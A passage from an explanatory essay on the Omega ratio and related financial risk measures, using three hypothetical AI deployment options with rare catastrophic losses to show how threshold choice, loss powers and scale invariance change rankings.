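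Keating and Shadwick might reply that Omega was never meant to be a single number. They say that it "omits none of the information in the distribution", which is true of the whole curve of Omega at every threshold. The mean is the threshold where the curve equals 1. At any other threshold τ, the expected shortfall is (mean − τ)/(Ω(τ) − 1). This shortfall is the area under F up to τ, and the rate at which it grows as τ increases is F(τ). The whole curve therefore determines the whole distribution, and Shadwick uses the same reasoning to prove that two distributions with the same curve must be identical.

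The Omega curves of the two versions of Restricted must therefore differ at some thresholds. At a threshold of −10, the original has an infinite Omega because its outcomes are never worse than −10, while the altered version has an Omega of 96. The two curves are identical at all thresholds from 0 upwards.

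## How the threshold decides the ranking

With the threshold at 0, Omega ranks Hardened first, Restricted second and Broad third. At a threshold of 30, where only annual profit above $30 million counts as a gain, Broad overtakes Restricted. At −10, Restricted overtakes Hardened. The ranking of the same three options changes only because the point from which Omega measures gains and losses has moved.

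Much of the research on Omega is about whether its rankings make sense for someone who dislikes risk. The usual test is stochastic dominance, which compares two options without anyone having to choose a threshold.

### First- and second-order dominance

Everyone who prefers more money to less would choose an option that has first-order dominance, such as Hardened when the alternative is Broad.

Second-order dominance requires agreement only among people who also dislike risk, meaning that an extra dollar is never worth more to them when they are richer. In Klar and Müller's test for it, the dominant option's expected shortfall must be no larger than the other's at every threshold.

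The altered version of Restricted swaps frequent small losses for a very rare loss of $500 billion. The original has second-order dominance over it because the original's expected shortfall is smaller at every threshold between −500,000 and 0 and equal at all others. The original does not have first-order dominance, because the altered version is much less likely to lose anything.

### What the theorem guarantees

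Klar and Müller prove that an option that first-order dominates another never has the lower Omega, whatever the threshold. For second-order dominance, this is guaranteed only at thresholds up to the dominant option's mean.

The proof is short when the two options have the same mean. Omega equals 1 + (mean − τ)/expected shortfall. At a given threshold τ, mean − τ is the same for both options, and the dominant option's expected shortfall is no larger than the other's. If τ is below the mean, the fraction is positive, so a smaller shortfall raises Omega and the dominant option scores at least as high. If τ equals the mean, both options score 1. If τ is above the mean, the fraction is negative, so a smaller shortfall lowers Omega and the dominant option scores no higher than the other.

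In *Stochastic Dominance and Omega Ratio*, Guo, Jiang and Wong (2017) extend the argument to options with unequal means. The dominant option's mean is at least as high as the other option's, so for thresholds up to that mean, its fraction has the larger numerator and the smaller denominator. At higher thresholds, the dominant option's higher mean raises its score while its smaller shortfall lowers it, and either effect can be larger.

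In their counterexample, one prospect pays 10 for certain, and the other pays 1 with probability 2/3 and 11 with probability 1/3. Anyone who dislikes risk would take the certain 10, since the gamble averages only 4.33. But at a threshold of 10.5, the certain 10 has an Omega of 0 because it is below the threshold, while the gamble has an Omega of about 0.03.

### The dispute over consistency

For some years, researchers claimed in published papers that Omega always respects second-order dominance. Guo and colleagues trace the claim to Darsinos and Satchell (2004). Klar and Müller list Fong's *Stochastic dominance and the omega ratio* (2016) among the works that wrongly made it for every threshold.

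Caporin and colleagues challenged the claim with two imaginary funds whose daily returns follow bell curves. They modelled the first on the Dow Jones index from 1900 to 2013 and gave the second the same mean but twice the standard deviation. Every risk-averse investor should prefer the first. The first fund has the higher Omega ratio at thresholds below the mean, the two ratios are equal at the mean, and the second fund has the higher ratio at thresholds above it.

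This counterexample is valid, and Keating and Shadwick had already presented the same reversal as one of Omega's merits. An investor who needs more than the average return may have good reasons to gamble, but isn't risk-averse in the sense that second-order dominance assumes.

Caporin and colleagues concede that a threshold at or above the mean may look unrealistic if it stands for a minimum acceptable return. They also claim, mistakenly, that the conflict can arise when returns are lopsided, the means are equal and the threshold is below them. The proof above rules this out.

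In *Risk aversion vs. the Omega ratio*, Balder and Schweizer (2017) draw on the theorem to recommend using a benchmark's expected return as the threshold and discarding any Omega below one, as analysts already do with negative Sharpe ratios. An Omega below one means that the option's mean is below the threshold, where the guarantee can fail.

The advice to discard scores below one is cautious. Klar and Müller compare a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to a narrower one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer the narrower curve, and it has the higher Omega up to a threshold of about 1.67, where both curves score 0.185. Following the advice would discard some correct rankings at thresholds between 1.5 and 1.67.

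### Why the theorem leaves the hard case open

An option cannot second-order dominate another if it has a lower mean or a lower worst outcome. At a threshold above every possible outcome, an option's expected shortfall is the threshold minus its mean, so the option with the lower mean has the larger shortfall. At a threshold between the two worst outcomes, only the option with the lower worst outcome has any shortfall.

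Hardened has a higher mean than Restricted, but its worst outcome is far worse, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of Broad and Restricted. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to either pair at any threshold.

Risk-averse people disagree about these pairs, so better mathematics could not close this gap. Someone with a mild dislike of risk would choose Hardened for the extra $60 million a year, while someone who could not accept any chance of a $100 billion loss would choose Restricted. Among the three options, the theorem covers only the comparison between Hardened and Broad, where Hardened was already the obvious choice.

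The guarantee is also weak where it applies, because it rules out a lower score for the dominant option but allows a tie. The original Restricted dominates the altered one, and the threshold of 0 is well below their shared mean, yet both have an Omega of 76. An analyst could follow Balder and Schweizer's advice exactly and still see no difference between the two versions.

### Two reversals

The table gives Omega for the three options at several thresholds, in millions of dollars a year.

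| Threshold | Broad | Restricted | Hardened | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 111 | infinite | 11,089 | Restricted, Hardened, Broad |
| −10 | 10.8 | infinite | 1,078 | Restricted, Hardened, Broad |
| −5 | 10.2 | 171 | 515 | Hardened, Restricted, Broad |
| 0 | 9.6 | 76 | 327 | Hardened, Restricted, Broad |
| 20 | 7.4 | 12.7 | 112 | Hardened, Restricted, Broad |
| 30 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 76 | Hardened, Broad, Restricted |
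| 50 | 4.4 | 0 | 38 | Hardened, Broad, Restricted |

Broad overtakes Restricted at a threshold of about 27. When τ rises from 0 to 30, Restricted's gain in a good year shrinks from 40 to 10, and its shortfall in a bad year grows from 10 to 40. Its Omega falls from 76 to 4.8. Broad's gain in a good year shrinks from 100 to 70, and its shortfall in a catastrophe grows only from 100,000 to 100,030, so its Omega falls only from 9.6 to 6.4. Broad now ranks higher, although it is no safer than before.

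The other reversal happens at a threshold of about −9, where Restricted overtakes Hardened. An ordinary bad year then falls short by only 1, so the frequent small losses that hurt Restricted's score nearly vanish. The shortfall from Hardened's catastrophe barely shrinks, so its share of Hardened's expected shortfall rises from a third at a threshold of 0 to five-sixths at −9 and all of it from −10 downwards.

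At both crossing points, every option involved has a mean above the threshold and an Omega well above one. These reversals therefore occur within the range that the theorem covers and that Balder and Schweizer recommend. Staying inside that range prevents Omega from contradicting second-order dominance, but someone can still get a different winner by moving the threshold.

The people who choose the threshold may also have a stake in the result. A developer that wanted to release Broad could say that its staff and computers would earn $30 million a year on another project, so any deployment that earns less should count as a loss. This would be an ordinary way to set a minimum acceptable return in finance. That threshold would also rank Broad above Restricted without anyone having to argue that a one in ten thousand chance of losing $100 billion is tolerable.

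### A threshold inside the tail

Keating and Shadwick give an example in which the danger shows only at a very low threshold. They mix three bell curves into a symmetrical distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.8, and compare it with a single bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. The mixture is almost three times as likely to produce a loss of four standard deviations. Yet it has a lower kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, at 2.65 compared with 3 for the single curve. Analysts often read a lower kurtosis as a sign of lower risk.

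At thresholds below −12.2, the mixture has the lower Omega ratio, which reflects its worse tail. Between −12.2 and about −3.5, it has the higher ratio. An investor might consider a threshold of −10 cautious because it is well into the losses, but would still pick the asset with the worse tail.

For the deployment options, a threshold of −1,000 lies inside the tail, so only the catastrophe falls below it. Hardened's Omega is then 100 times Broad's, because Broad's catastrophe is 100 times as likely. At a threshold of 0, Hardened's Omega is only 34 times Broad's, because the ordinary losses they share also count.

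The size of a catastrophe also matters somewhat more. A loss of $100 billion now weighs 99 times as much as an equally likely loss of $2 billion, up from 50 times at a threshold of 0.

But with such a low threshold, any loss smaller than $1 billion counts as a gain. A deployment certain to lose $900 million every year would have an infinite Omega, tie with Restricted and beat Hardened. This absurd result doesn't violate the theorem, because Hardened's worst outcome is a loss of more than $900 million and so Hardened doesn't dominate that deployment.

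The scores also become hard to interpret. Broad's Omega at −1,000 is 111, higher than Restricted's at 0, because even a year that loses $10 million now counts as a gain of $990 million. A rule that sets a minimum Omega must therefore also specify the threshold. With a minimum of 100, Broad would fail at a threshold of 0 and pass at −1,000.

### Whether a lower threshold means more caution

People who use Omega often choose the threshold to match their risk appetite, setting it lower if they are more cautious. Klar and Müller give an example in which this works. An investment's return follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The investor can sell a call option with a strike of 3, which gives up any return above 3 in exchange for a fixed payment. On average, the investor gives up 0.083.

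Investors with higher thresholds value the chance of a large gain more, so they require a higher price to sell the option. An investor with a threshold of 1 would accept a certain payment of as little as 0.029, about a third of the option's average value. The lowest acceptable price equals the average value at a threshold of 2, then rises to 0.32 at a threshold of 3 and 1.03 at a threshold of 4.

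Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2023), in *Comparative risk aversion vs. threshold choice in the Omega ratio*, examine when this pattern holds. They start with a risky prospect, add a small extra risk that leaves the average outcome unchanged, and calculate how much money would restore the original Omega. If a lower threshold means more caution, that amount should rise as the threshold falls.

It does so under two conditions. Roughly, these are that the probability of very bad outcomes falls at least exponentially as the outcomes get worse, and that the extra risk is no larger in good outcomes than in bad ones. The normal distribution meets the first condition, but Student's t-distribution, which looks similar but has heavier tails, does not.

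Balter and colleagues simulated a bell curve and a t-distribution with a million draws, centring each on 2 with a scale of 0.04 and adding a small independent risk. With the bell curve, the compensation rose steadily as the threshold fell. With the t-distribution, it rose until the threshold reached about 1.93, then fell. The expected shortfall far out in a heavy tail is already so large that a small extra risk barely adds to it.

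Balter and colleagues note that one of the main reasons people give for using Omega is that it can handle heavy tails. Omega does produce a score when the tail is heavy, which some other methods cannot, but the threshold may no longer reflect the user's attitude to risk. This is a problem for ranking AI deployments, where the difficulty comes from heavy tails.

The condition on where the extra risk falls can fail just as easily. Suppose Hardened's developer added a bet to every good year, winning or losing another $200 million on a coin flip. At a threshold of 0, Hardened's Omega would fall from 327 to about 3. At −1,000, the threshold that looks most cautious, it would stay at 11,089, because losing the bet would leave the developer only $100 million down for the year.

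Balter and colleagues describe a way to find someone's threshold by asking about simple choices. One investment returns 1% or 3% with equal probability, and another returns 0% or 4% with equal probability. The person is asked how much would have to be added to both of the second investment's returns to make the two equally attractive. An answer of half a percentage point implies a threshold of 1.5%. The method assumes that the person's preferences follow Omega, and the researchers leave open whether a threshold found in one setting carries over to another. An executive's answers about these investments seem a poor guide to the right threshold for an AI deployment with a one in a million chance of losing $100 billion.

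### Choosing a threshold for AI

The most natural reference point is not deploying, which corresponds to a threshold of 0. This threshold makes for a weak test, because any option with a positive mean has an Omega above one, so Broad passes despite its tail. It also doesn't determine how far above one the score should be.

A company that already uses a system might prefer to compare new options with it. If that system is Restricted, Balder and Schweizer's advice gives a threshold equal to Restricted's mean, 37.5. Restricted then scores exactly 1, Broad 5.6 and Hardened 58.

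When the threshold is the benchmark's mean, another option scores above 1 exactly when its own mean is higher, which is why Broad beats Restricted here. A replacement with a slightly higher mean would beat the present system however bad the replacement's tail was. Omega can still separate the challengers from one another, as it does with Broad and Hardened, but the present system's safety does not improve its rank against them.

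One could instead base the threshold on the benchmark's bad outcomes. *Omega and Sharpe ratio* reports that Sharma and colleagues set it at the market benchmark's CVaR, the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases. Restricted averages −10 over its worst 5% of years, and at that threshold its Omega is infinite.

But a more dangerous incumbent makes the standard more lenient. If Broad were already in use, the threshold would be −$144 million, the average over its worst 5% of years, and a new system could lose $140 million a year without recording a shortfall.

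A legal definition of catastrophe has the advantage that the developer doesn't choose it. The billion-dollar figure in the Californian and New York laws would put the threshold at −1,000, which exposes the tails of Broad and Hardened but treats every smaller loss as a gain. Those laws also count deaths and serious injuries, which can't be placed on the axis until someone assigns them a monetary value. And the laws were written to define which risks are catastrophic, while Omega uses the threshold to mark the point where a deployment starts to be worthwhile.

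With a threshold of 0, Omega mainly compares ordinary profits with expected losses of every size, while with a threshold of −1,000 it mainly reflects expected losses beyond a billion dollars. Using a single Omega value for both purposes discards most of the information about one of them.

### Comparing whole curves

Keating and Shadwick propose looking at Omega at every threshold. They call crossings between two Omega curves "commonplace" and say that the same pair can cross several times. When the curves don't cross, the threshold doesn't affect the ranking. Guo and colleagues call this Omega ratio dominance, meaning that one option's Omega is at least as high as the other's at every threshold.

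First-order dominance guarantees an Omega at least as high at every threshold, so Hardened's curve is never below Broad's. Klar and Müller point out that the reverse is not true, so the curves can also rank a few pairs that first-order dominance cannot. For example, equal chances of 2, 4 or 12 have an Omega at least as high as equal chances of 0, 5 or 10 at every threshold, but there is no first-order dominance because the middle outcome is worse.

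But comparing whole Omega curves does not rank Restricted against either of the other two deployments. Restricted has an infinite Omega at any threshold between −100,000 and −10, where the others have finite ones, but it scores 0 at any threshold between 40 and 100, where the others have positive scores. Whole curves will fail to give a ranking whenever the safer deployment's best possible outcome is worse than the riskier one's and its worst possible outcome is better, which is true of most choices where anyone would want help.

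Balter and colleagues suggest using the plot to shortlist the options that rank first at some threshold, then studying those with other tools. Broad would not make the list, since Hardened scores higher at every threshold where Broad's Omega is finite and above zero. The choice would then be between Hardened and Restricted, and would depend on whether an extra $60 million a year justifies a one in a million chance each year of losing $100 billion. If the safeguards behind Hardened did not work, the choice would be between Broad and Restricted, and would depend on whether an extra $50 million a year justifies a one in 10,000 chance each year of the same loss.

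## Measures that penalise large losses more heavily

Omega counts losses in proportion to their size, so it gives Restricted the same score as the altered version with a one in a million chance of losing $500 billion. Raising each shortfall to a power before averaging separates the two. The result is a lower partial moment of order n:

LPM_n(τ) = E[max(τ − X, 0)^n]

Peter Fishburn's general model of risky choice, published in 1977, measures risk by raising each shortfall below a threshold to a power n and averaging over all outcomes, with those at or above the threshold counting as 0. If n is 0, every shortfall counts as 1 regardless of size, so the average is the probability of a loss. If n is 1, the average is the expected shortfall, which is Omega's denominator. If n is 2, a loss ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

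### From Omega to the Sortino ratio

Kaplan and Knowles (2004), in *Kappa*, turned these averages into a family of scores:

Kappa_n(τ) = (mean − τ) / LPM_n(τ)^(1/n)

The root in the denominator converts the figure back into dollars. Kappa of order 2 is the Sortino ratio, which many investors use in place of the Sharpe ratio. Kappa of order 1 divides the mean minus τ by the expected shortfall, so it equals Sharpe-Omega, which is Ω − 1.

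With the threshold at 0, Broad's catastrophe contributes 0.0001 × 100,000², or a million, to its second-order moment, and its ordinary losses contribute about 2. The square root of the moment is about 1,000, so Broad's Sortino ratio is 87.8/1,000, or 0.09. Hardened's moment is about 10,002, so its ratio is 97.7/100, or 0.98. Restricted has only ordinary losses, so its moment is 0.05 × 10², or 5, and its ratio is 37.5/2.24, or 16.8.

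| Order n | Broad | Restricted | Hardened | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,800 | 1,500 | 24,200 | Hardened, Broad, Restricted |
| 1 (Omega minus 1) | 8.6 | 75 | 326 | Hardened, Restricted, Broad |
| 2 (Sortino) | 0.09 | 16.8 | 0.98 | Restricted, Hardened, Broad |
| 3 | 0.02 | 10.2 | 0.10 | Restricted, Hardened, Broad |
| Limit as n grows | 0.0009 | 3.75 | 0.0010 | Restricted, Hardened, Broad |

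As n rises, Restricted overtakes Broad at about 0.7 and Hardened at about 1.3. Omega ranks Hardened above Restricted as long as the annual probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 92,000. The Sortino ratio would do so only if that probability were below about 1 in 310 million.

The Sortino ratio also separates the two versions of Restricted. The altered version scores 0.075 and the original 16.8. An n below 1 has the opposite effect. At n = 0.5, Kappa strongly favours the altered version, because taking square roots gives a loss of $500 billion only about 220 times the weight of a loss of $10 million.

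The probability ratio does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, but Kappa at a very high order n has a different weakness, because it barely depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Hardened's catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than Broad's, but taking the nth root means that this shrinks the denominator only tenfold at n = 2 and less than fivefold at n = 3. As n grows, the denominator approaches the worst possible loss, which is $100 billion for both options.

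### Separate powers for gains and losses

Kappa's numerator uses the plain mean. The Farinelli-Tibiletti ratio raises gains to a power as well. León and Moreno (2015), in *Lower Partial Moments under Gram Charlier Distribution*, write it as

FT(τ) = E[max(X − τ, 0)^q]^(1/q) / E[max(τ − X, 0)^m]^(1/m)

Omega is the case where q and m are both 1. Setting q to 1 and m to 2 gives the upside potential ratio, which is 0.10 for Broad, 17 for Restricted and 0.98 for Hardened. A higher m represents a stronger dislike of huge losses, and a higher q represents a stronger taste for what Tibiletti (2008) calls "potential high stakes" in *Sharpe Thinking in Asset Ranking with One-Sided Measures*.

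For the three deployment options, any value of q, the power on gains, of 1 or more gives almost the same result, because each option has only one size of gain. The choice of q would matter if Broad also had a one in ten thousand chance of a $100 billion windfall. With both powers at 2, Broad's score would rise from 0.10 to 1.005, just above Hardened's 0.99. Its Omega would rise only from 9.6 to 10.6, far below Hardened's 327. Anyone who raises the power on losses out of fear of catastrophe should therefore probably leave the power on gains at 1, because a higher power can let a rare windfall offset an equally rare disaster.

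Caporin and colleagues give an even more general formula. It measures gains and losses from separate thresholds, raises them to separate powers, and uses two more thresholds to decide which outcomes to include. Omega sets all four thresholds to the same value and both powers to 1. Each extra parameter lets the score fit someone's preferences more closely, but it also gives an analyst another way to change which deployment ranks first.

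### What could justify a power

Fishburn showed that a lower partial moment can represent a person's attitude to risk. In Kaplan (2011), *A Primer on Quantitative Risk Measures*, the value of an outcome is the outcome itself, minus a penalty if it falls below the threshold:

u(x) = x − k × max(τ − x, 0)^n

Averaging over all outcomes gives the mean minus k times the lower partial moment. León and Moreno associate n below 1 with risk seeking, n equal to 1 with risk neutrality and n above 1 with risk aversion. These labels describe attitudes to the size of losses below the threshold. Even when n is 1, a person with a positive k gives a dollar of loss more weight than a dollar of gain.

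Both n and k affect the choice. When n is 2, this person prefers Restricted to Hardened only if k is above about 0.006 (with amounts in millions of dollars). At that value, the penalty on a loss of $10 million is only $600,000, but the penalty on a loss of $100 billion is about $60 trillion. The Sortino ratio doesn't use k, so it ranks Restricted first even for people who would find that penalty absurd.

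*Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) estimated n for 224 managers from American, Canadian and European companies to see which powers describe real decisions. One question offered a certain loss of $10 or an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. If a manager chose the gamble, which implied an n below 1, a computer raised the probability p of losing $20 until the manager was indifferent, adjusting the other outcome to keep the two options' averages equal. At that point 10^n = p × 20^n, so p = 1/2^n. Indifference at a p of 0.7, for instance, implies an n of about 0.5.

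Of the 224 managers, 158 had an average n below 1 when no loss could ruin them, and about half were below 0.5. At n = 0.5, Broad's lower partial moment is 0.09 and Restricted's is 0.16. Broad would then have the higher mean and the lower measured risk, so Fishburn's model would rank it above Restricted for any positive k.

The managers became more cautious when a loss could bankrupt the company. Laughhunn and his co-researchers told 75 of them that losing $20 million would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. In questions that included such a loss, 48 of the 75 had an n above 1, compared with 34 in questions that did not. The choices were hypothetical and the managers were not a random sample. The study also concerns losses to the managers themselves or their companies, so it is weak guidance for a deployment whose catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

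The argument for setting n to 1 is that every life or dollar lost matters equally. Suppose one policy causes ten deaths every year, and another carries a one in a million chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, or 0.01 deaths a year on average. When n is 2, the two policies have the same lower partial moment, because 10² and 0.000001 × 10,000² both equal 100. Someone who treats them as equally risky accepts a thousand times as many expected deaths to avoid having them happen together, and people at risk from small accidents could reasonably object to that.

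The argument for a higher n is that some losses are impossible to recover from. A company that lost $10 million a year for ten thousand years would lose the same $100 billion that Broad loses in one catastrophe, but it could earn the money back along the way, whereas a company that loses it all at once may not survive. Similarly, a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, so the total harm would be greater than the number of deaths multiplied by the harm of one death.

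The price of the catastrophe may be too low for this reason, but it doesn't follow that squaring the loss gives the right price. If ruin costs a company its future profits, an analyst can add those profits to the $100 billion and keep n at 1. Squaring penalises a loss of $2 billion 40,000 times as heavily as a loss of $10 million, whether or not the company could survive the larger loss. A higher n is therefore a rough substitute for omitted costs, and is most useful when nobody can estimate them.

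Mathematics alone cannot settle which power to raise losses to. *A Sharper Ratio* proves that when returns depart from the bell curve, no measure that ranks risks correctly can, in general, be independent of the investor's preferences. Using Omega still means choosing a power of 1, even though its formula doesn't show one.

### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the outcomes in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, instead of raising losses to a power. It grew out of value at risk, or VaR, which is the smallest loss among those cases. Kaplan illustrates the difference with three investments that each have a 5% chance of losing 30% or more. All three have a VaR of 30%, but their CVaRs are 37%, 47% and 49%.

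VaR works badly for the three deployment options. At the 1% level, it is a loss of $10 million for all of them, because both catastrophes are rarer than 1%. CVaR includes the catastrophes, but its value depends heavily on the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged. The table gives that average in millions of dollars.

| Worst fraction of years | Broad | Restricted | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
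| 5% | −144 | −10 | +54 |
| 2% | −510 | −10 | −15 |
| 1% | −1,010 | −10 | −20 |
| 0.01% | −100,000 | −10 | −1,010 |
| 0.0001% | −100,000 | −10 | −100,000 |

Hardened gains an average of $54 million a year over its worst 5% of years. In a million years, the worst 5% would be 50,000 years. On average, these would include one catastrophe, 19,999 ordinary bad years and 30,000 good years that earn $100 million each. The good years would earn $3 trillion in total, far more than the $100 billion lost in the catastrophe and the roughly $200 billion lost in the ordinary bad years.

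A 5% CVaR may suit a fund whose bad outcomes happen every few years, but it averages a one in a million event with 49,999 other outcomes. Restricted ranks above Hardened only when the tail fraction is about 2.1% or less. An analyst who wanted to measure the catastrophe alone would have to set the fraction at one in a million, which requires knowing roughly how rare the catastrophe is.

Researchers already apply CVaR to AI systems. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use it to choose between chains of AI agents that can perform the same task. In one of their examples, a drone can reach a room by two routes, each flown by a different pair of agents. Each agent's loss depends on how close the drone comes to an obstacle, and a route's loss is the larger of its two agents' losses. Their algorithm looks for the route with the lowest VaR or CVaR. Distance is easy to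 measure, but it does not capture the severity of a crash, because it is zero both when a drone scrapes a wall and when it hits and injures someone.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply CVaR to toxic replies from language models. They prefer it to a single quantile such as VaR, which can underestimate the risk because it ignores losses beyond that quantile. Their method generates several replies to each prompt and discards those that an automatic scorer rates above a cut-off. They set the cut-off using replies that people have also rated, so that the average of the worst human ratings stays below a chosen level with high confidence. The main results assume that ratings have a maximum, which is natural for a rating scale but means that the worst imaginable reply scores no higher than any other reply with the maximum rating.

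The Rachev ratio extends CVaR to gains. It divides the average gain in a chosen fraction of the best cases by the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst, and ignores everything in between. With both fractions at 1%, the ratio is 0.1 for Broad, 4 for Restricted and 5 for Hardened. With both at 0.1%, Hardened's ratio drops to 0.9 and Restricted's stays at 4. With both at 5%, Hardened's worst cases average a gain, so its ratio is negative even though it looks safest at that level.

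A ratio of the mean to CVaR has the same problem. Hitaj and colleagues discuss a family of such ratios, known as RAROC, and set the score to infinity when the risk measure in the denominator shows no loss. With a 5% CVaR, Hardened would have an infinite RAROC despite its chance of losing $100 billion.

### Expectiles

Expectiles are the inverse of Omega, because they give the threshold at which Omega equals a required ratio. At the expectile of level q, Omega equals (1 − q)/q, so at the 1% expectile it equals 99.

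*Portfolio Optimization with Expectile and Omega Functions* repeats Bellini and Di Bernardino's comparison of expectiles with VaR. At the 1% level, VaR is the smallest amount one must add to every outcome to make a gain 99 times as likely as a loss. VaR is therefore related to the ratio of the probabilities of gain and loss as expectiles are related to Omega.

All three deployment options have the same VaR at this level, but their expectiles are −$884 million for Broad, −$1.9 million for Restricted and +$23 million for Hardened. Broad would need an extra $884 million every year to reach an Omega of 99, while Hardened could lose $23 million every year and still reach it. If the required Omega rises above about 880, Restricted ranks above Hardened.

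Expectiles do not penalise large losses any more heavily than Omega does, but they have some technical advantages. For any level up to one half, the expectile risk of two combined positions is never more than the sum of their separate risks. VaR can violate this rule, so it can make diversification appear to increase risk. Expectiles are also measured in dollars, which makes them easier to interpret than a ratio.

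### Rules for a ranking score

Instead of choosing a formula and then looking for its faults, one can start from rules, as Hitaj and colleagues do. Their rule about mixing a risky position X with a certain amount c, called cash-quasiconcavity, requires that for any share λ between 0 and 1 the score r satisfies

r(λX + (1 − λ)c) ≥ min{r(X), r(c)}

They prove that Omega obeys this rule, as well as their rule that a better outcome never lowers the score.

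Omega fails a stricter rule that applies the same condition to mixtures of two risky positions. Suppose one bet wins 4 on heads and loses 6 on tails, and another bet on the same coin toss does the reverse. Each has an Omega of 4/6, or 0.67. A position made up of half of each bet always loses 1, so its Omega is 0.

The failure occurs only when Omega is below 1, which means that the mean is below the threshold. If the bets won 6 and lost 4, each would have an Omega of 1.5, and holding half of each would earn a certain 1, so the combined Omega would be infinite. All three deployment options have an Omega above 1 at a threshold of 0, so this objection matters little for them in practice.

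The treatment of not deploying matters more. It has no Omega under the ordinary formula, but Hitaj and colleagues assign an infinite Omega to any position that never loses, which includes not deploying. They say that an infinite score for a zero payoff suits passive investors who regard doing nothing as the best starting point. Under this convention, not deploying ranks above Hardened and every other option that can lose money.

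One version of the gain-loss ratio is Kappa of order 1, which ranks the three options in the same order as Omega. But it gives a position that always pays zero a score of 0, which puts not deploying last, while Omega puts it first. The two measures are nearly identical, and they differ here purely by convention. A company would do better to decide separately whether to deploy at all.

The rules also allow many kinds of score, including ones based on expected utility, quantiles and even the h-index, a measure of scientists' citations. They don't require a score to distinguish Restricted from its altered version, and Omega satisfies them without doing so. The theory also assumes that outcomes are bounded, so it doesn't cover the hardest cases.

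### Losses without a limit

Suppose that, for large x, the probability of a loss larger than x is proportional to 1/x^a, so that a smaller a means a heavier tail. The lower partial moment of order n is finite only if a is greater than n. If a is 1 or less, the expected shortfall is infinite, and Omega is 0 for any deployment with a finite expected gain. Two such deployments would tie at 0 even if losses of every large size were a hundred times less likely under one of them.

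When the expected loss is infinite, switching to another measure in this section rarely helps. CVaR is also infinite, and expectiles require a finite mean. Raising n, the power applied to losses, makes the problem worse. If the tail index a is 1.5, for example, Omega still works, but the Sortino ratio has an infinite denominator and gives every such option a score of 0. The measures that penalise large losses most heavily are therefore the first to fail when the tail is heavy. The probability of a loss is always finite, but it ignores the size of the loss.

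One response is to cap the loss, perhaps at the value of everything in the world, but the score may then depend mostly on the cap. Suppose the chance of losing more than $1 billion is one in ten thousand, and a is 0.5. Losses beyond the first $1 billion then add $1.8 million a year to the expected shortfall if the cap is $100 billion, and $63 million a year if it is $100 trillion.

Another response is to compare the distributions directly. If one deployment makes every large loss a hundred times less likely than another does and is otherwise the same, it has first-order dominance over the other, and preferring it doesn't require a finite average. This works for options like Hardened and Broad, where only the tail differs. It cannot determine whether a higher ordinary profit is worth a heavier tail.

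### Chichilnisky's argument

Capping the loss creates a different problem. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky argued that expected utility is insensitive to rare events when utility is bounded.

Suppose one option's expected utility is higher than another's by d, and no two outcomes differ in utility by more than R. Adding a catastrophe of probability p to the better option can lower its expected utility by at most p × R, so if p is below d/R, the ranking cannot change, however bad the catastrophe is. For example, if an option is ahead by $60 million a year and no outcome can cost more than $100 trillion, a catastrophe rarer than about one in 1.7 million cannot reverse the ranking.

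Chichilnisky regarded this as a defect. Her axioms require a ranking to be continuous and linear in utility, and sensitive to both rare and frequent events. The rankings that satisfy them are weighted sums of expected utility and a second term that responds only to what happens in events of vanishingly small probability. This second term can change a ranking however rare the catastrophe becomes.

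Defenders of expected utility can reply that it gives some weight to every catastrophe with a positive probability. That weight is the harm multiplied by the probability, and in any particular comparison a low enough probability makes it too small to matter. Kenneth Arrow defended this idea with the example of someone who can gain one cent by accepting a tiny risk of death. People accept tiny risks of death for small benefits whenever they cross a road to buy something, even though refusing the cent sounds sensible.

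The remedy is also hard to use. Its second part needs an endless series of ever rarer events to act on, and a table with three possible outcomes has none. Even where such a series exists, the proof that suitable second parts exist gives no formula for one. Analysts would have to choose a second part and decide how much weight to give it, so two who accept all the axioms could still disagree about the ranking.

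A workable substitute is a weighted average of the mean and the worst outcome. Among the deployment options, Restricted overtakes Broad when the weight on the worst outcome exceeds only about 0.05%, and overtakes Hardened when it exceeds about 0.06%. These thresholds are close because Broad and Hardened have the same worst outcome, and Hardened's safeguards affect only the mean. Making Hardened's catastrophe another million times rarer would leave its threshold at about 0.06%, so a developer judged this way would have little reason to make a catastrophe less likely unless it could rule the catastrophe out altogether.

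## Why the ratio misses the scale and repetition of a deployment

A developer worried about Broad's catastrophe might start with a pilot, releasing the system to a thousandth of the intended customers. If every outcome shrinks in proportion, a good year earns $100,000, an ordinary bad year loses $10,000, and the catastrophe costs $100 million instead of $100 billion. The pilot is far less dangerous than the full release, but with the threshold at 0 both have an Omega of 9.6.

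### Why size cancels out

Multiply every outcome X by a positive constant c. Gains stay gains and losses stay losses, so max(cX, 0) = c × max(X, 0) and max(−cX, 0) = c × max(−X, 0). The same factor then comes out of both averages:

Ω = (c × E[max(X, 0)]) / (c × E[max(−X, 0)]) = E[max(X, 0)] / E[max(−X, 0)]

The pilot's expected gain is 0.098 instead of 98, and its expected shortfall is 0.0102 instead of 10.2, so the ratio is 9.6 in both cases. A release a thousand times larger than Broad, with a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, would also score 9.6.

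At a threshold of 0, the probability ratio, the Sharpe ratio and Kappa of every order have the same property, called scale invariance. The mean, CVaR and expectiles do not, because they are amounts of money. For example, the average outcome over the worst 1% of years is a loss of about $1 billion for Broad and about $1 million for the pilot.

A smaller release might make the catastrophe less likely rather than less damaging. With a thousandth of the customers, the chance that one of them is a capable attacker may be a thousandth as large, while a successful attack would still do $100 billion of damage. The probability of catastrophe would fall from one in ten thousand to one in ten million. The expected shortfall would again be 0.0102, and Omega would again be 9.6.

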